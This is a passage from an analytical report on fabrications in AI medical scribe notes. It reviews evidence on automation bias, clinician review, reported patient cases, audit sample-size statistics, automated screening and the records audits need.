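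Better software may not solve the problem. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites evidence that people become more prone to the bias as automation becomes more accurate, and so less able to catch the remaining failures. Training, prompts to verify and deliberate exposure to the software's mistakes have had little success in reducing the bias. Some people look directly at the information that would reveal an error without registering it. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care warned in 2025 that clinicians are "susceptible to automation bias" when they accept scribes' output as accurate and complete.

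However, physicians do not always defer to AI. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In the 48 cases where the physician was right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own answer 31 times (64.6%). They kept it in 8 of the 23 cases where they thought a cited source supported the AI, compared with 23 of the other 25.

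The citations may not explain the whole difference, since some wrong answers were probably more convincing to begin with. Still, the result suggests a risk for scribes that link each sentence of a note to a passage in the transcript. A doctor who reads the passage carefully could catch a fabrication, but one who only sees that there is a relevant-looking passage might trust the false sentence more. The physicians in the experiment also wrote down their own answers before seeing the machine's, an advantage that scribe users usually lack.

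### How many errors reviewers catch

The most useful experiment would insert known fabrications into AI scribes' drafts, return the drafts to the clinicians who saw the patients, and count how many fabrications remain in the signed notes. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The existing evidence comes from studies that used other kinds of text or other kinds of reviewers.

In *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) had two doctors look for planted errors in 569 clinical notes. Each note contained one error or none, and the doctors correctly judged which in 79.6% and 71.6% of cases. Guessing would have been right about half the time. They did worse at finding the faulty sentence, where both scored about 66%. These scores also count notes without errors, so they don't give the share of errors the doctors caught.

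The test was in some ways easier than checking a scribe's draft. The doctors knew that errors were common and had no other task. In the notes from real patients, each planted error also had to contradict at least two other parts of the text, whereas a scribe's fabrication need not contradict anything. In other ways the test was harder, because the doctors had never met the patients and many of the errors required them to recognise a wrong diagnosis or treatment.

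More encouragingly, *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider health care, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If these are percentages of notes, review cleared about seven in eight affected notes. But speech recognition often leaves misheard words that make no sense in context, and a language model tends to smooth them away. *For the record* adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, since the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

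It also cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, many of the GPs in the survey by Blease and colleagues, who saw 26 to 30 patients a day, would spend about two hours a day editing. In an Australian hospital trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a medical officer complained that double-checking "could take just as long as if you were writing it yourself".

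Editing records give some idea of what clinicians do with drafts. Taylor and colleagues had data on edits to 960 notes at the University of California, Davis. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. These figures don't establish that physicians' vigilance is failing, although the commentary in Medical Economics presents them as evidence of it. In the same pilot, physicians who assessed 356 drafts had no concerns about 68% of them, so many drafts may have needed no correction, and a physician can also read a note carefully without changing it.

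The average share of words that physicians changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, although they all used the same scribe. Specialty and writing style explain some of this variation, but the physicians probably didn't all check equally well. A hospital that measured only how well a few conscientious volunteers reviewed their notes could badly overestimate how safe its signed notes are.

Other studies describe the errors that clinicians remove. In 200 encounters analysed for *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, the most common edits concerned orders such as tests and procedures (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%). Many of these edits added detail without correcting anything false. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* had found a spouse's transplant recorded as the patient's own, and a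 discussion of another patient's chemotherapy that the scribe picked up when a nurse came into the room. Review catches some dangerous errors, but edits don't show which ones clinicians overlooked.

### What clinicians report about their scribes

*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the largest collection of feedback, which physicians at a large US hospital system submitted through the Abridge scribe between June 2024 and October 2025. The data covered 50,123 encounters and 470 physicians. Only 467 encounters (0.93%) had a written comment. All of the comments came from 55 physicians, one of whom wrote 151.

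After removing comments unrelated to safety, the researchers grouped the remaining 390 by subject. The largest group, 72 comments, concerned medication errors such as wrong names, doses or instructions. Another 60 concerned the history and treatment plan, including conditions that the patient did not have, and 37 concerned statements attributed to the wrong person. A group of 67 comments about sleep medicine seems to reflect one specialist who wrote a lot of feedback, so it doesn't show that the scribe was worse at sleep medicine.

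The 0.93% figure is not an error rate, because some comments were positive or about formatting, and physicians can correct an error without commenting on it. A rough comparison suggests that they usually do. At the 11.5% hallucination rate from the UC Davis pilot, 50,123 encounters would produce about 5,800 drafts with a hallucination. Not all 390 safety comments described a hallucination, but even if they had, physicians would have commented on about one in 15. Dai and colleagues call their findings signals that safety problems exist, not measurements of how common those problems are.

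Surveys reach more of the users who don't report problems, but they measure how many people saw errors, not how many notes contained them. In the Australian trial, 100 clinicians used a scribe in 7,499 consultations over 16 weeks. Of the 43 who answered the survey, 47% (about 20) had seen hallucinations, and about four of those said they happened frequently. The hallucinations included invented drugs, drug allergies, blood pressure readings and smoking status. Since use ranged from none to 38 consultations a week, someone who saw one hallucination in hundreds of notes could count the same as someone who saw one in five.

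The trial's abstract also reports that clinicians accepted 58% of the scribe's outputs without modification. That figure is the average overlap in wording between 21 drafts and the final notes, not the share of drafts that clinicians signed unchanged.

Of the 141 scribe users surveyed by Blease and colleagues, 32% said they saw errors often or always, and 14% rated the errors they saw as significant to critical. Users reported more errors when several people were in the room, when the patient had a complex history or when the patient's first language was not English. Forty-one per cent corrected nearly all their drafts, while 16% corrected a tenth of them or fewer. The 16% may have received better drafts or checked them less carefully, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

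In a study from Hawaii, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026), 79 clinicians produced more than 25,600 notes in three months and rated 494 of their own drafts. The study had no comparison group. The clinicians rated 86.6% of these drafts favourably for accuracy according to the paper's text, but its table adds up to 84.6%. They gave 23 drafts (4.7%) one of the two lowest marks.

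Harvey and colleagues acknowledge that self-auditing is prone to bias. It has a more basic flaw as a way to find fabrications that affect care, because the auditor is the same person whose review is in question. If a doctor believes that an invented blood pressure reading is genuine, the doctor will rate the note as highly accurate and it will go into the record. The feedback comments and the two surveys have the same limitation. The number of hallucinations they show depends on how often clinicians catch them as well as how often they occur, and it could be very low if clinicians were missing nearly all of them.

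Clinicians also admit to incomplete checking. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital for *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026), including 56 who regularly used general chatbots such as ChatGPT to write clinical documents. These users said they verified an average of 70% of outputs line by line, and 64% had encountered an error that could have affected a patient. Those who trusted the tools more tended to check less, though the association was modest. People may exaggerate how much they check, so the true figure could be lower than 70%. Because these users were describing general chatbots, the results may not apply to AI scribes.

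### What patients find in their records

Patients who read their notes and letters can find errors that clinicians missed. Healthwatch England, the statutory body that represents patients, began looking into AI scribes after people told its local branches that scribes were causing errors in their records. Its *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) combines a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026 with 44 stories from people who chose to share their experiences.

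The poll measured attitudes, not errors. Sixty-nine per cent of respondents would feel more comfortable with scribes if their clinician clearly committed to checking the content. Of the 2,795 people who had attended an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware that a scribe was used. Many of their clinicians probably didn't use one, but a patient who doesn't know about a scribe has little reason to blame it for a strange sentence in a letter.

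One of the 44 stories came from a health care professional who found a misdiagnosis in the summary of their own appointment. The clinic eventually corrected it and called it a typo. The patient described the experience as very traumatising. Healthwatch says it is still unclear whether scribes' summaries contain more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians' own notes.

The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* summarises further Healthwatch cases that the Guardian had reported. One patient received a diagnosis of demyelination, damage to the coating around nerves that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The test result had read "null demyelination", meaning that there was none, but the scribe dropped the word "null", a clear example of lost negation.

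In the other cases, a scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name, left out advice to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication, and recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. The Next Web describes these cases as distorted versions of real sentences and says nobody was misled by a hallucinated fact. But if its account is right, the Prozac instruction was a fabrication, because it didn't come from any real sentence.

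*Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, August 2026) reported the case of Rebecca Green, an Australian patient who had agreed to let her urologist use a scribe. After kidney stone surgery, she read a letter from the urologist to her family doctor. It said she was taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms, which might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. Green, who says she has never taken them, was in tears. She was receiving compensation for a workplace injury and feared the letter could affect her case.

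The urologist apologised and corrected the letter but could not determine how the claim got there, saying only that it seemed to come from a dictation or transcription error. The scribe may have invented the drug use or misheard something real. In the letter Green read, the false claim also appeared as a possible explanation for a symptom, which made it look like part of the urologist's reasoning.

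Patients are good at catching this kind of error because they know their own history. They are less likely to catch an invented examination. A patient may know that nobody tapped her knee with a hammer but not realise that "reflexes symmetrical" implies somebody did. Many patients never read their notes, especially those who are very ill or have trouble reading.

### A false diagnosis that led to an appointment

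The clearest published case of invented text affecting care involved Annie, a tool from Anima Health that summarises incoming documents and suggests codes for the patient's record. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes how a healthy London man in his twenties, whose GP practice used Annie, was invited to diabetic eye screening although he did not have diabetes. Annie is not a scribe, because it worked from paperwork rather than listening to a consultation.

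The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. Annie's summary instead described chest pain, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, with a list of drugs and doses. It gave the hospital's name as "Health Hospital", on Care Road in "Health City". A nurse doing a routine blood test questioned the diabetes diagnosis, and the two of them found the summary in his record.

An NHS representative told Nolan that a staff member had noticed the mistake and started to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. Annie was already classed as a Class I medical device at the time, which did not prevent the error. The false diagnosis presumably led to the invitation, though Nolan's account doesn't prove this.

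A physician in the UC Davis pilot found the same false diagnosis of diabetes in a scribe's draft and rated it four out of five for potential harm. The Annie case gives some idea of what might have happened if the physician had missed it.

### Harm, near misses and wrong records

Some of these cases were near misses, some left a wrong entry in the record with no known effect, and others distressed the patient or changed their care.

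| Case | How far the error got | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Continue chemotherapy" | Draft | None; near miss |
| Spouse's transplant recorded as the patient's | Draft | None; near miss |
| Instruction to continue Prozac | Summary of the visit | Wrong record, no known effect on care |
| Psychedelic mushrooms | Letter to the family doctor | Distress, but no known change in care |
| Misdiagnosis called a typo | Summary that the patient read | Distress, but no known change in care |
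| Missing "null" | Patient received a false diagnosis | No known treatment or injury |
| Diabetes in Annie's summary (not a scribe) | GP record | Brief worry and a needless screening invitation |

None of these patients is known to have suffered a physical injury, and no published case appears to show that a fabrication in a scribe's note caused one. That is weak reassurance, because people might never connect the harm to the scribe, as with the invented penicillin allergy. HSSIB's inquiry may find such cases, since its investigators can see records that journalists can't.

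The distress is real harm, though it falls well short of a serious injury under American reporting rules. Errors can also cost patients money or take up their time. MDLinx's *'Please, please proofread your AI notes'* quotes an unnamed patient whose record came under scrutiny during medical leave after errors appeared in AI-written notes. Other clinicians had copied the errors into their own notes. An anonymous account is weak evidence, but this one is plausible, since clinicians copied old notes into new ones long before AI scribes existed.

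### From a false sentence to an injury

A fabrication injures a patient only if it gets through review, someone reads it, it changes a decision, and the decision causes harm. Researchers have measured how often scribes write fabrications, but not how often any of the later steps happens.

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, a November 2026 simulation, gives some evidence about the second step, in which the reader may be another AI system. Researchers added AI-generated notes to old hospital records and had language models summarise them. Tentative diagnoses with no support in the record passed into the summaries, and standard quality measures did not detect them. A clinician agreed with the automated evaluator in 22 of 24 cases about whether a diagnosis had spread. Because the added notes were artificial, the simulation shows that fabrications can spread this way but not how often they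 do in real hospitals.

The table shows how many of a million drafts would reach each step under two sets of guesses. It starts from the UC Davis figure that 2.5% of drafts contain a potentially serious hallucination. Each percentage in brackets is the assumed share of notes from the previous step that reach the current one.

| Step | Evidence | Notes left, low guess | Notes left, high guess |
|---|---|---|---|
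| The scribe writes a potentially serious fabrication | Physicians' ratings of 356 drafts | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| It survives review | Errors found by patients; no rate | 1,250 (5%) | 7,500 (30%) |
| Someone reads it later | One simulation and one anonymous account; no rate | 625 (50%) | 6,000 (80%) |
| It changes a decision | The Annie case, from a different kind of product; no rate | 63 (10%) | 1,800 (30%) |
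| The decision injures the patient | No confirmed case | 6 (10%) | 360 (20%) |

The high guesses imply about 60 times as many injuries as the low ones, although both start with the same scribe and error rate. Neither set of guesses is absurd. A more accurate audit of drafts would do little to narrow the gap, because nearly all the uncertainty is about what happens after the scribe writes the draft.

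Multiplying averages could also mislead, because the steps are not independent. Reviewers catch strange errors most easily, so the fabrications that remain are likely to be plausible, and later readers will tend to believe them too. If 10% of all fabrications would change a decision, the figure for those left in signed notes could be different. Researchers could avoid this problem by identifying fabrications in drafts and following each one through the signed note and into the patient's later care, provided they warned the clinician about any dangerous ones.

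## How many notes must be checked to find a rare fabrication

Researchers have to find a fabrication before they can trace its effect on a patient's later care, and dangerous fabrications in signed notes may be so rare that most audits would contain none. Nobody has measured how often they occur, so anyone planning an audit has to start with an assumed rate. The calculation here uses one note in 10,000, which is near the low end of the earlier guesses for fabrications that change a decision. It also assumes at first that reviewers recognise every such fabrication when they compare a note with its recording.

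### The chance of seeing at least one

Suppose a fraction *p* of signed notes contains a dangerous fabrication and auditors draw notes at random. The chance that a single note is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* notes are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one fabrication, the chance of seeing none has to be 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

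At one in 10,000, this gives −2.9957 / −0.000100005, or 29,956 notes. When *p* is small, the sample needed is about 3/*p*, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*.

| Illustrative rate | Notes needed for a 95% chance of at least one | Shortcut (3/*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 300,000 |

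Finding a fabrication is much easier than measuring how often fabrications occur. If one note in 10,000 contained a fabrication, a sample of 30,000 notes would contain three on average, but finding exactly three would be compatible with any rate from about one in 48,000 to one in 3,400.

Reviewers also miss some fabrications, and if they recognise only 80% of those they read, the sample has to grow from 30,000 notes to about 37,500. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) makes the same allowance in planning checks of records of AI systems taking tests. With perfect reviewers, 59 records with no flaws found would be needed to rule out a flaw rate above 5%. The paper raises this to about 75 if people catch 80% of the flaws, and 120 if an automated scanner catches half.

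### What 200 clean notes rule out

If auditors check *n* notes and find no fabrications, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true fabrication rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting on any series of more than 30 patients with no complications.

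If an audit of 200 notes finds no dangerous fabrications, the 95% upper limit on the fabrication rate is about 3/200, or 1.5%. A health system that signs a million notes a year could therefore have 15,000 with a dangerous fabrication and still have about a 5% chance of passing the audit. At much lower rates, it would usually pass.

| Illustrative true rate | Chance that all 200 notes are clean |
|---|---|
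| 1 in 40 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% |

Physicians at UC Davis found potentially serious hallucinations in one in 40 drafts, so an audit that found none in 200 signed notes would be good evidence that clinicians were removing many of them. But 200 notes are too few to distinguish a remaining rate of one in 10,000 from zero.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), in its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, asks health organisations to report the share of scribe notes with a clinically significant error. The target for finalised notes is "zero known clinically significant errors", but the framework does not specify how many notes to check. A hospital that checks 20 notes is more likely to meet this target than one that checks 2,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guidance paper on reviewing side effects, recommends asking of any claim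 of zero events how thoroughly people looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

Drug companies already use the rule of three when a side effect is discovered only after a drug goes on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance tells them to estimate the side effect's frequency from the number of patients studied and advises against using the rate of spontaneous reports. The method can make a side effect look more common than it is, because a small trial gives a high upper limit.

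Zero is an unrealistic benchmark when some events would occur even without the product being studied. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of 1,250 patients who received an inhaled painkiller. If none had developed liver problems, the researchers could have ruled out a rate above 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases in such a population even without the drug, so they added comparison groups. Scribe auditors face the same difficulty because clinicians' own notes also contain invented entries.

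### Detecting a change after an update

To detect the faulty update in the earlier example, which doubled fabrications from one in 1,000 notes to two in 1,000, auditors could compare random samples from before and after it. The number of notes they need from each version is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the chance of declaring a rise or fall when the rate has not changed. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the assumed size. With rates of 0.001 and 0.002, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.002995 / 0.000001, or about 23,500 notes per version.

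The audit needs this many notes because the comparison depends on a few dozen fabrications. On average, auditors would find 23.5 in the old sample and 47 in the new one. Chance alone typically moves the difference between two such counts by about 8.4. The expected difference of 23.5 is 2.8 times that, which matches the sum of 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula. With half as many notes, the expected difference would be only twice the typical chance variation, and auditors would miss the change about half the time.

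| Illustrative change | Notes needed per version |
|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 430 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |

A hospital can therefore detect large changes in the overall rate of fabrications by checking a few hundred notes per version, but not small changes. From a sample of 115 notes, Fox and colleagues estimated that between 20.5% and 36.6% of notes had a verified error, and they warn that a sample this size cannot distinguish two products whose error rates differ by ten percentage points.

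Common fabrications are an unreliable early warning for dangerous ones, because an update may not make every kind more frequent. An update could stop a scribe from inventing follow-up appointments but make it invent more drug allergies. The overall fabrication rate would then fall while the notes became more dangerous.

### Clustered errors

All these figures are based on the assumption that notes are independent, meaning that a fabrication in one note does not make a fabrication in another more likely. But fabrications may cluster in the notes of a clinician who mumbles, in a specialty with unusual vocabulary or in a template with a heading for an examination that the clinician rarely performs. If they do, reading a hundred notes from one clinician reveals less than reading one note from each of a hundred clinicians.

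Statisticians estimate the penalty with a *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

In this formula, *m* is the number of notes from each clinician, and ρ measures how alike one clinician's notes are, from 0 (no more alike than notes from different clinicians) to 1 (identical). If auditors take 100 notes from each clinician and ρ is 0.01, the design effect is 1.99, so they need about 46,800 notes per version to detect the doubling instead of 23,500. With 20 notes from each clinician, the design effect falls to 1.19 and they need about 28,000. These values of *m* and ρ are illustrative, and nobody appears to have measured ρ for dangerous fabrications.

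Allowing for several possible errors coming from the same consultation can make a confidence interval much wider. In Fox and colleagues' study, the interval for the share of possible errors that reviewers upheld was 8.9% to 12.1% with this allowance and 9.72% to 11.29% without it. The wider interval is about what they would have got from a quarter as many possible errors, if all were independent. The effect was much smaller for their main result, the share of notes with an error.

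Clustering can also hide a fault completely. Suppose a scribe invents normal examinations only with a template that two of a health system's 100 clinics use. If auditors pick ten clinics at random, there is an 81% chance that they miss both, and reading more notes from those ten clinics would not reveal the fault.

A simple random sample of all signed notes avoids most of this problem if the hospital only wants to describe the notes it sampled from. The problem returns when auditors pick clinicians or clinics first, or want to draw conclusions about other clinicians and future months. Physicians also use scribes unevenly. During the two-month UC Davis pilot, Taylor and colleagues counted between 10 and 809 scribe notes per physician, and the heaviest user produced more than a tenth of the total.

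### Reading more of the risky notes

Auditors can reduce the work by focusing on notes more likely to contain a dangerous fabrication. In Fox and colleagues' study, the largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication, with 111 of the 618 verified findings. The study also found invented examinations in notes of telephone calls. A hospital could sort its notes by whether they add a drug or an allergy, and by whether the visit was remote.

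Suppose 200,000 of a million notes fall into the high-risk group and contain 80 of the 100 dangerous fabrications. The rate in that group is four in 10,000, so auditors would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous fabrication after reading about 7,500 of its notes, a quarter of the 30,000 needed when sampling from all the notes.

The sample no longer represents all notes, so auditors have to weight the results. If they read 10,000 notes from each group, each high-risk note they read represents 20 notes and each other note represents 80. Finding four fabrications in the high-risk sample and none in the other gives an estimate of 4 × 20 = 80 fabrications per million notes. Without weighting, four in 20,000 would give an estimate of 200 per million.

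*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) shows how much weighting can change an error estimate in real data. Its researchers oversampled risky passages in machine translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. AI reviewers found major errors in 6.9% of the sample, but the weighted estimate for the whole collection was 2.9%.

Large weights make the estimate unstable. If auditors found one fabrication in their sample of the 10,000 lower-risk notes, the estimate would double from 80 to 160. If they found none, the upper limit for that group would still be 240 by the rule of three. They can't skip the group, because they would then learn nothing about fabrications in notes they didn't consider risky.

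Pinterest uses this approach every day to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that oversampling items with high risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample 6 to 11 times. In a simulation, moderate oversampling narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but extreme oversampling made it 2.9 times as wide as moderate oversampling did. Pinterest can detect relative week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5%, but its AI model labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy.

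Targeting also helps auditors who want to correct records. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), clinicians checked an AI model's account of patients' treatment histories. To reduce the remaining error to 5%, they had to check 44.6% of patients when they reviewed the most doubtful cases first, and 81.9% when they chose patients at random.

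### A million notes through an automated screen

A health system could also have an AI model compare every note with its transcript and send suspicious ones to people for review. The model's *sensitivity* is the share of notes with a dangerous fabrication that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of notes without one that it leaves alone. Suppose sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 99%, which may be optimistic for real checkers.

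| | Dangerous fabrication | No dangerous fabrication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only one in 112 of the checker's flags is correct. The checker wrongly flags just 1% of the notes without a dangerous fabrication, but there are 9,999 such notes for every note that has one. Reviewers who reject a hundred flags in a row may start rejecting correct ones out of habit.

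Improving specificity helps far more than improving sensitivity. Raising sensitivity to 99% would find nine more fabrications, and one flag in 102 would be correct. Raising specificity to 99.9% instead would cut false alarms to about 1,000, and one flag in 12 would be correct. *The First Positive* (2022) gives the example of a medical condition that affects one person in 250,000. If a test catches every case but wrongly flags one healthy person in 13,000, only 4.9% of positive results are right. Lowering its sensitivity to 90% reduces that only to 4.5%.

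People have to check the flags because a formula cannot reliably subtract the false ones. In principle, an analyst who knows that the checker wrongly flags 1% of notes can deduct those false flags from the total and calculate that there are 100 fabrications. But if the true rate is 1.01%, the same calculation gives about 212. Nobody is likely to know the false alarm rate to the nearest hundredth of a percentage point, and it could change with the mix of patients.

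*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes a way to combine machine and human ratings. If the machine's ratings explain 70% of the variation in people's ratings, then 65 human reviews and 2,000 machine ratings can estimate an average rating as precisely as 200 human reviews alone. This saving would almost disappear for rare fabrications if people reviewed notes at random. In the million-note example, the flags explain less than 1% of the variation in which notes contain a dangerous fabrication, because nearly all the flags are false. People should therefore check all or a large share of the flagged notes, and a random sample of the rest.

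### What the unflagged notes reveal

The random sample is necessary because the flags don't show what the checker missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, describes a set of conversations in which an automated judge flagged nothing but people confirmed 23 defects, and no statistical correction can recover the true rate from zero flags.

Health researchers have used the same two-stage design. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), an AI model screened 1,570 messages, and physicians then reviewed 100 of them, half flagged and half unflagged. A review of that size can reveal common errors. But if physicians find no errors in 50 unflagged messages, then by the rule of three, up to 6% of the other unflagged messages could still contain them.

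When fabrications are rare, even a large sample gives a very imprecise estimate of how many there are. In the million-note example, the checker missed 10 fabrications, but the auditors don't know that. The table shows what they could conclude if they read some of the unflagged notes and found no fabrication.

| Unflagged notes read | Chance of finding none | Upper limit on missed fabrications if they find none | Lowest plausible sensitivity |
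|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 95% | About 600 | 13% |
| 20,000 | 82% | About 150 | 38% |
| 100,000 | 34% | About 30 | 75% |

If the auditors read 5,000 unflagged notes and found no fabrications, they would have 90 confirmed fabrications and an upper limit of about 600 missed ones, so the checker might be catching 90% of fabrications or only 13%. Finding one would still not give a reliable estimate. Each note in the sample represents about 198 unflagged notes, so the auditors would estimate 198 missed fabrications, nearly 20 times the true number.

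Mohl and colleagues had this problem even with much more common flaws. They calculated that a usable estimate of sensitivity requires about 100 confirmed cases, which means screening about 1,000 records by hand if one in ten has a flaw. If only one in 10,000 has a flaw, people would have to read a million notes. Even after oversampling flagged records, the researchers struggled to reach 100 cases. They estimated one scanner's sensitivity at 74%, with an interval from 42% to 100%.

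A sample of a few thousand unflagged notes is still worth reading because it could reveal that a checker misses hundreds of dangerous fabrications per million notes, although it is too small to detect a rate of ten per million.

### Turning minutes into staff

The staffing estimates below assume that a reviewer takes ten minutes to compare a whole note with its recording, as in the earlier estimate for a monthly audit, and two minutes to check a single flagged sentence. They also assume that a full-time reviewer works 1,600 hours a year. All these times are illustrative.

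| Task | Notes | Minutes per note | Hours | Full-time reviewers for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a random sample with a 95% chance of containing a 1-in-10,000 fabrication | 30,000 | 10 | 5,000 | 3.1 |
| Compare two versions for a rise from 1 to 2 in 1,000 | 47,000 | 10 | 7,833 | 4.9 |
| Check every flag from a million notes | 10,089 | 2 | 336 | 0.2 |
| Read a random sample of unflagged notes | 5,000 | 10 | 833 | 0.5 |

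Checking the flags and the unflagged sample would take about 1,170 hours and find about 90 fabrications, if reviewers recognised every correct flag. Reading 30,000 notes at random would take more than four times as long and find about three. Reviewers would spend most of their time in the two-stage plan on the random sample of unflagged notes, so it would be tempting to cut that sample.

Automated screening also costs money. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on AI models to examine 565 notes, or 94 cents each. At that price, screening a million notes would cost about $940,000. Their method processes each note twelve times, so a simpler checker would be cheaper, though possibly less accurate. A hospital could also screen a random tenth of those notes for about $94,000, which would produce around nine true flags and 1,000 false ones.

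Asking clinicians to review their own notes may save less effort than it appears to. At UC Davis, physicians took a median of 38 seconds to enter a rating, but that covers only filling in the form, not comparing the note with a recording. Even so, most of them fell short of their quota.

### One hospital or fifty

A hospital that checks 500 random notes a month would need five years to read 30,000. To detect a rise from one to two fabrications in 1,000 notes, it would need 47 months of checks on each version of the scribe, and the vendor would probably have replaced both versions by then. The UC Davis pilot would have been too small to detect rare fabrications even if reviewers had read every note. If all 7,545 scribe notes had been free of fabrications, the pilot would have ruled out only rates above about one in 2,500.

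Fifty hospitals that each checked 500 notes a month would together check 25,000, which would take about 4,200 hours. If they used the same scribe and received the update on the same day, they could compare notes from the month before the update with notes from the month after.

Clustering raises the number of notes needed here too. If notes from the same hospital are slightly alike, with an illustrative ρ of 0.001, the design effect for 500 notes per hospital is 1.5. The comparison then needs about 35,000 notes per version, or 70 hospitals. Comparing each hospital with itself before and after the update would avoid some of that increase, because many differences between hospitals stay the same from month to month.

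A very large health system could check 30,000 notes on its own. That would be just over 1% of the about 2.5 million encounters in the Permanente evaluation. Greene's *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* describes a quality assurance feedback loop as key to Kaiser Permanente's safe deployment, which began with a 10-week pilot in early 2024.

For any one of the pooled hospitals, finding no dangerous fabrications in 500 notes would rule out only rates above about one in 170. A local fault that made them ten times as common as elsewhere could easily go unnoticed, and it would barely change the pooled rate. With 500 notes a month, the hospital can watch for a large change in the total rate of fabrications of all kinds. If that rate doubled from 5% of its notes to 10%, the hospital would have a better than 80% chance of detecting the rise within a month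 of the update.

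## What records and checks an active system needs

All of these audits compare notes with recordings, which many health systems delete within weeks. An active system therefore needs a rule for what to keep before it can check anything.

### What to keep for each note

| Record | Why auditors need it |
|---|---|
| Audio | Settles what people said, including words that speech recognition missed |
| Transcript | Makes checking faster and separates speech recognition errors from drafting errors |
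| First draft | Shows what the software wrote before anyone edited it |
| Signed note and later amendments | Shows what other clinicians could read, and when |
| Edit log | Shows which sentences the clinician changed or deleted |
| Product, software version and time of drafting | Lets auditors find other notes with the same fault |
| Template and custom instructions | Reveals faults that occur with only one template |
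| Visit type and specialty | Allows fair comparisons and exposes impossible examinations |
| Patient data supplied to the scribe | Separates an invented drug from one copied out of an old record |
| List of places the text went | Lets staff correct every copy |

A transcript can't fully replace the audio, because speech recognition may have caused an error in the note before the language model began writing. Ekstrom proposes an audit that checks the software's steps in order. It would measure how many words the speech recognition gets wrong for each language, accent and dialect group, then how often the software identifies the right speaker, and then which clinical facts the note omits.

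A clinician's own note of the visit is no substitute either. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the companion paper to their audit of three scribes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Their standard was strict, since a good note can leave things out. Still, an auditor who treated such notes as the truth would blame the scribe for some of the clinicians' errors.

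The lack of version tracking is a serious gap, since Fox and colleagues could date the notes in their audit but not identify the software versions. A date may not identify the version if a vendor releases an update gradually, because two clinics may be using different versions on the same day. A useful identifier would change whenever the vendor changed the speech recognition, the language model or the model's writing instructions. NHS England tells organisations to review changes in functionality in case they alter a scribe's regulatory status. But a vendor can replace the language model without adding any function, so the contract should also require notice of model changes.

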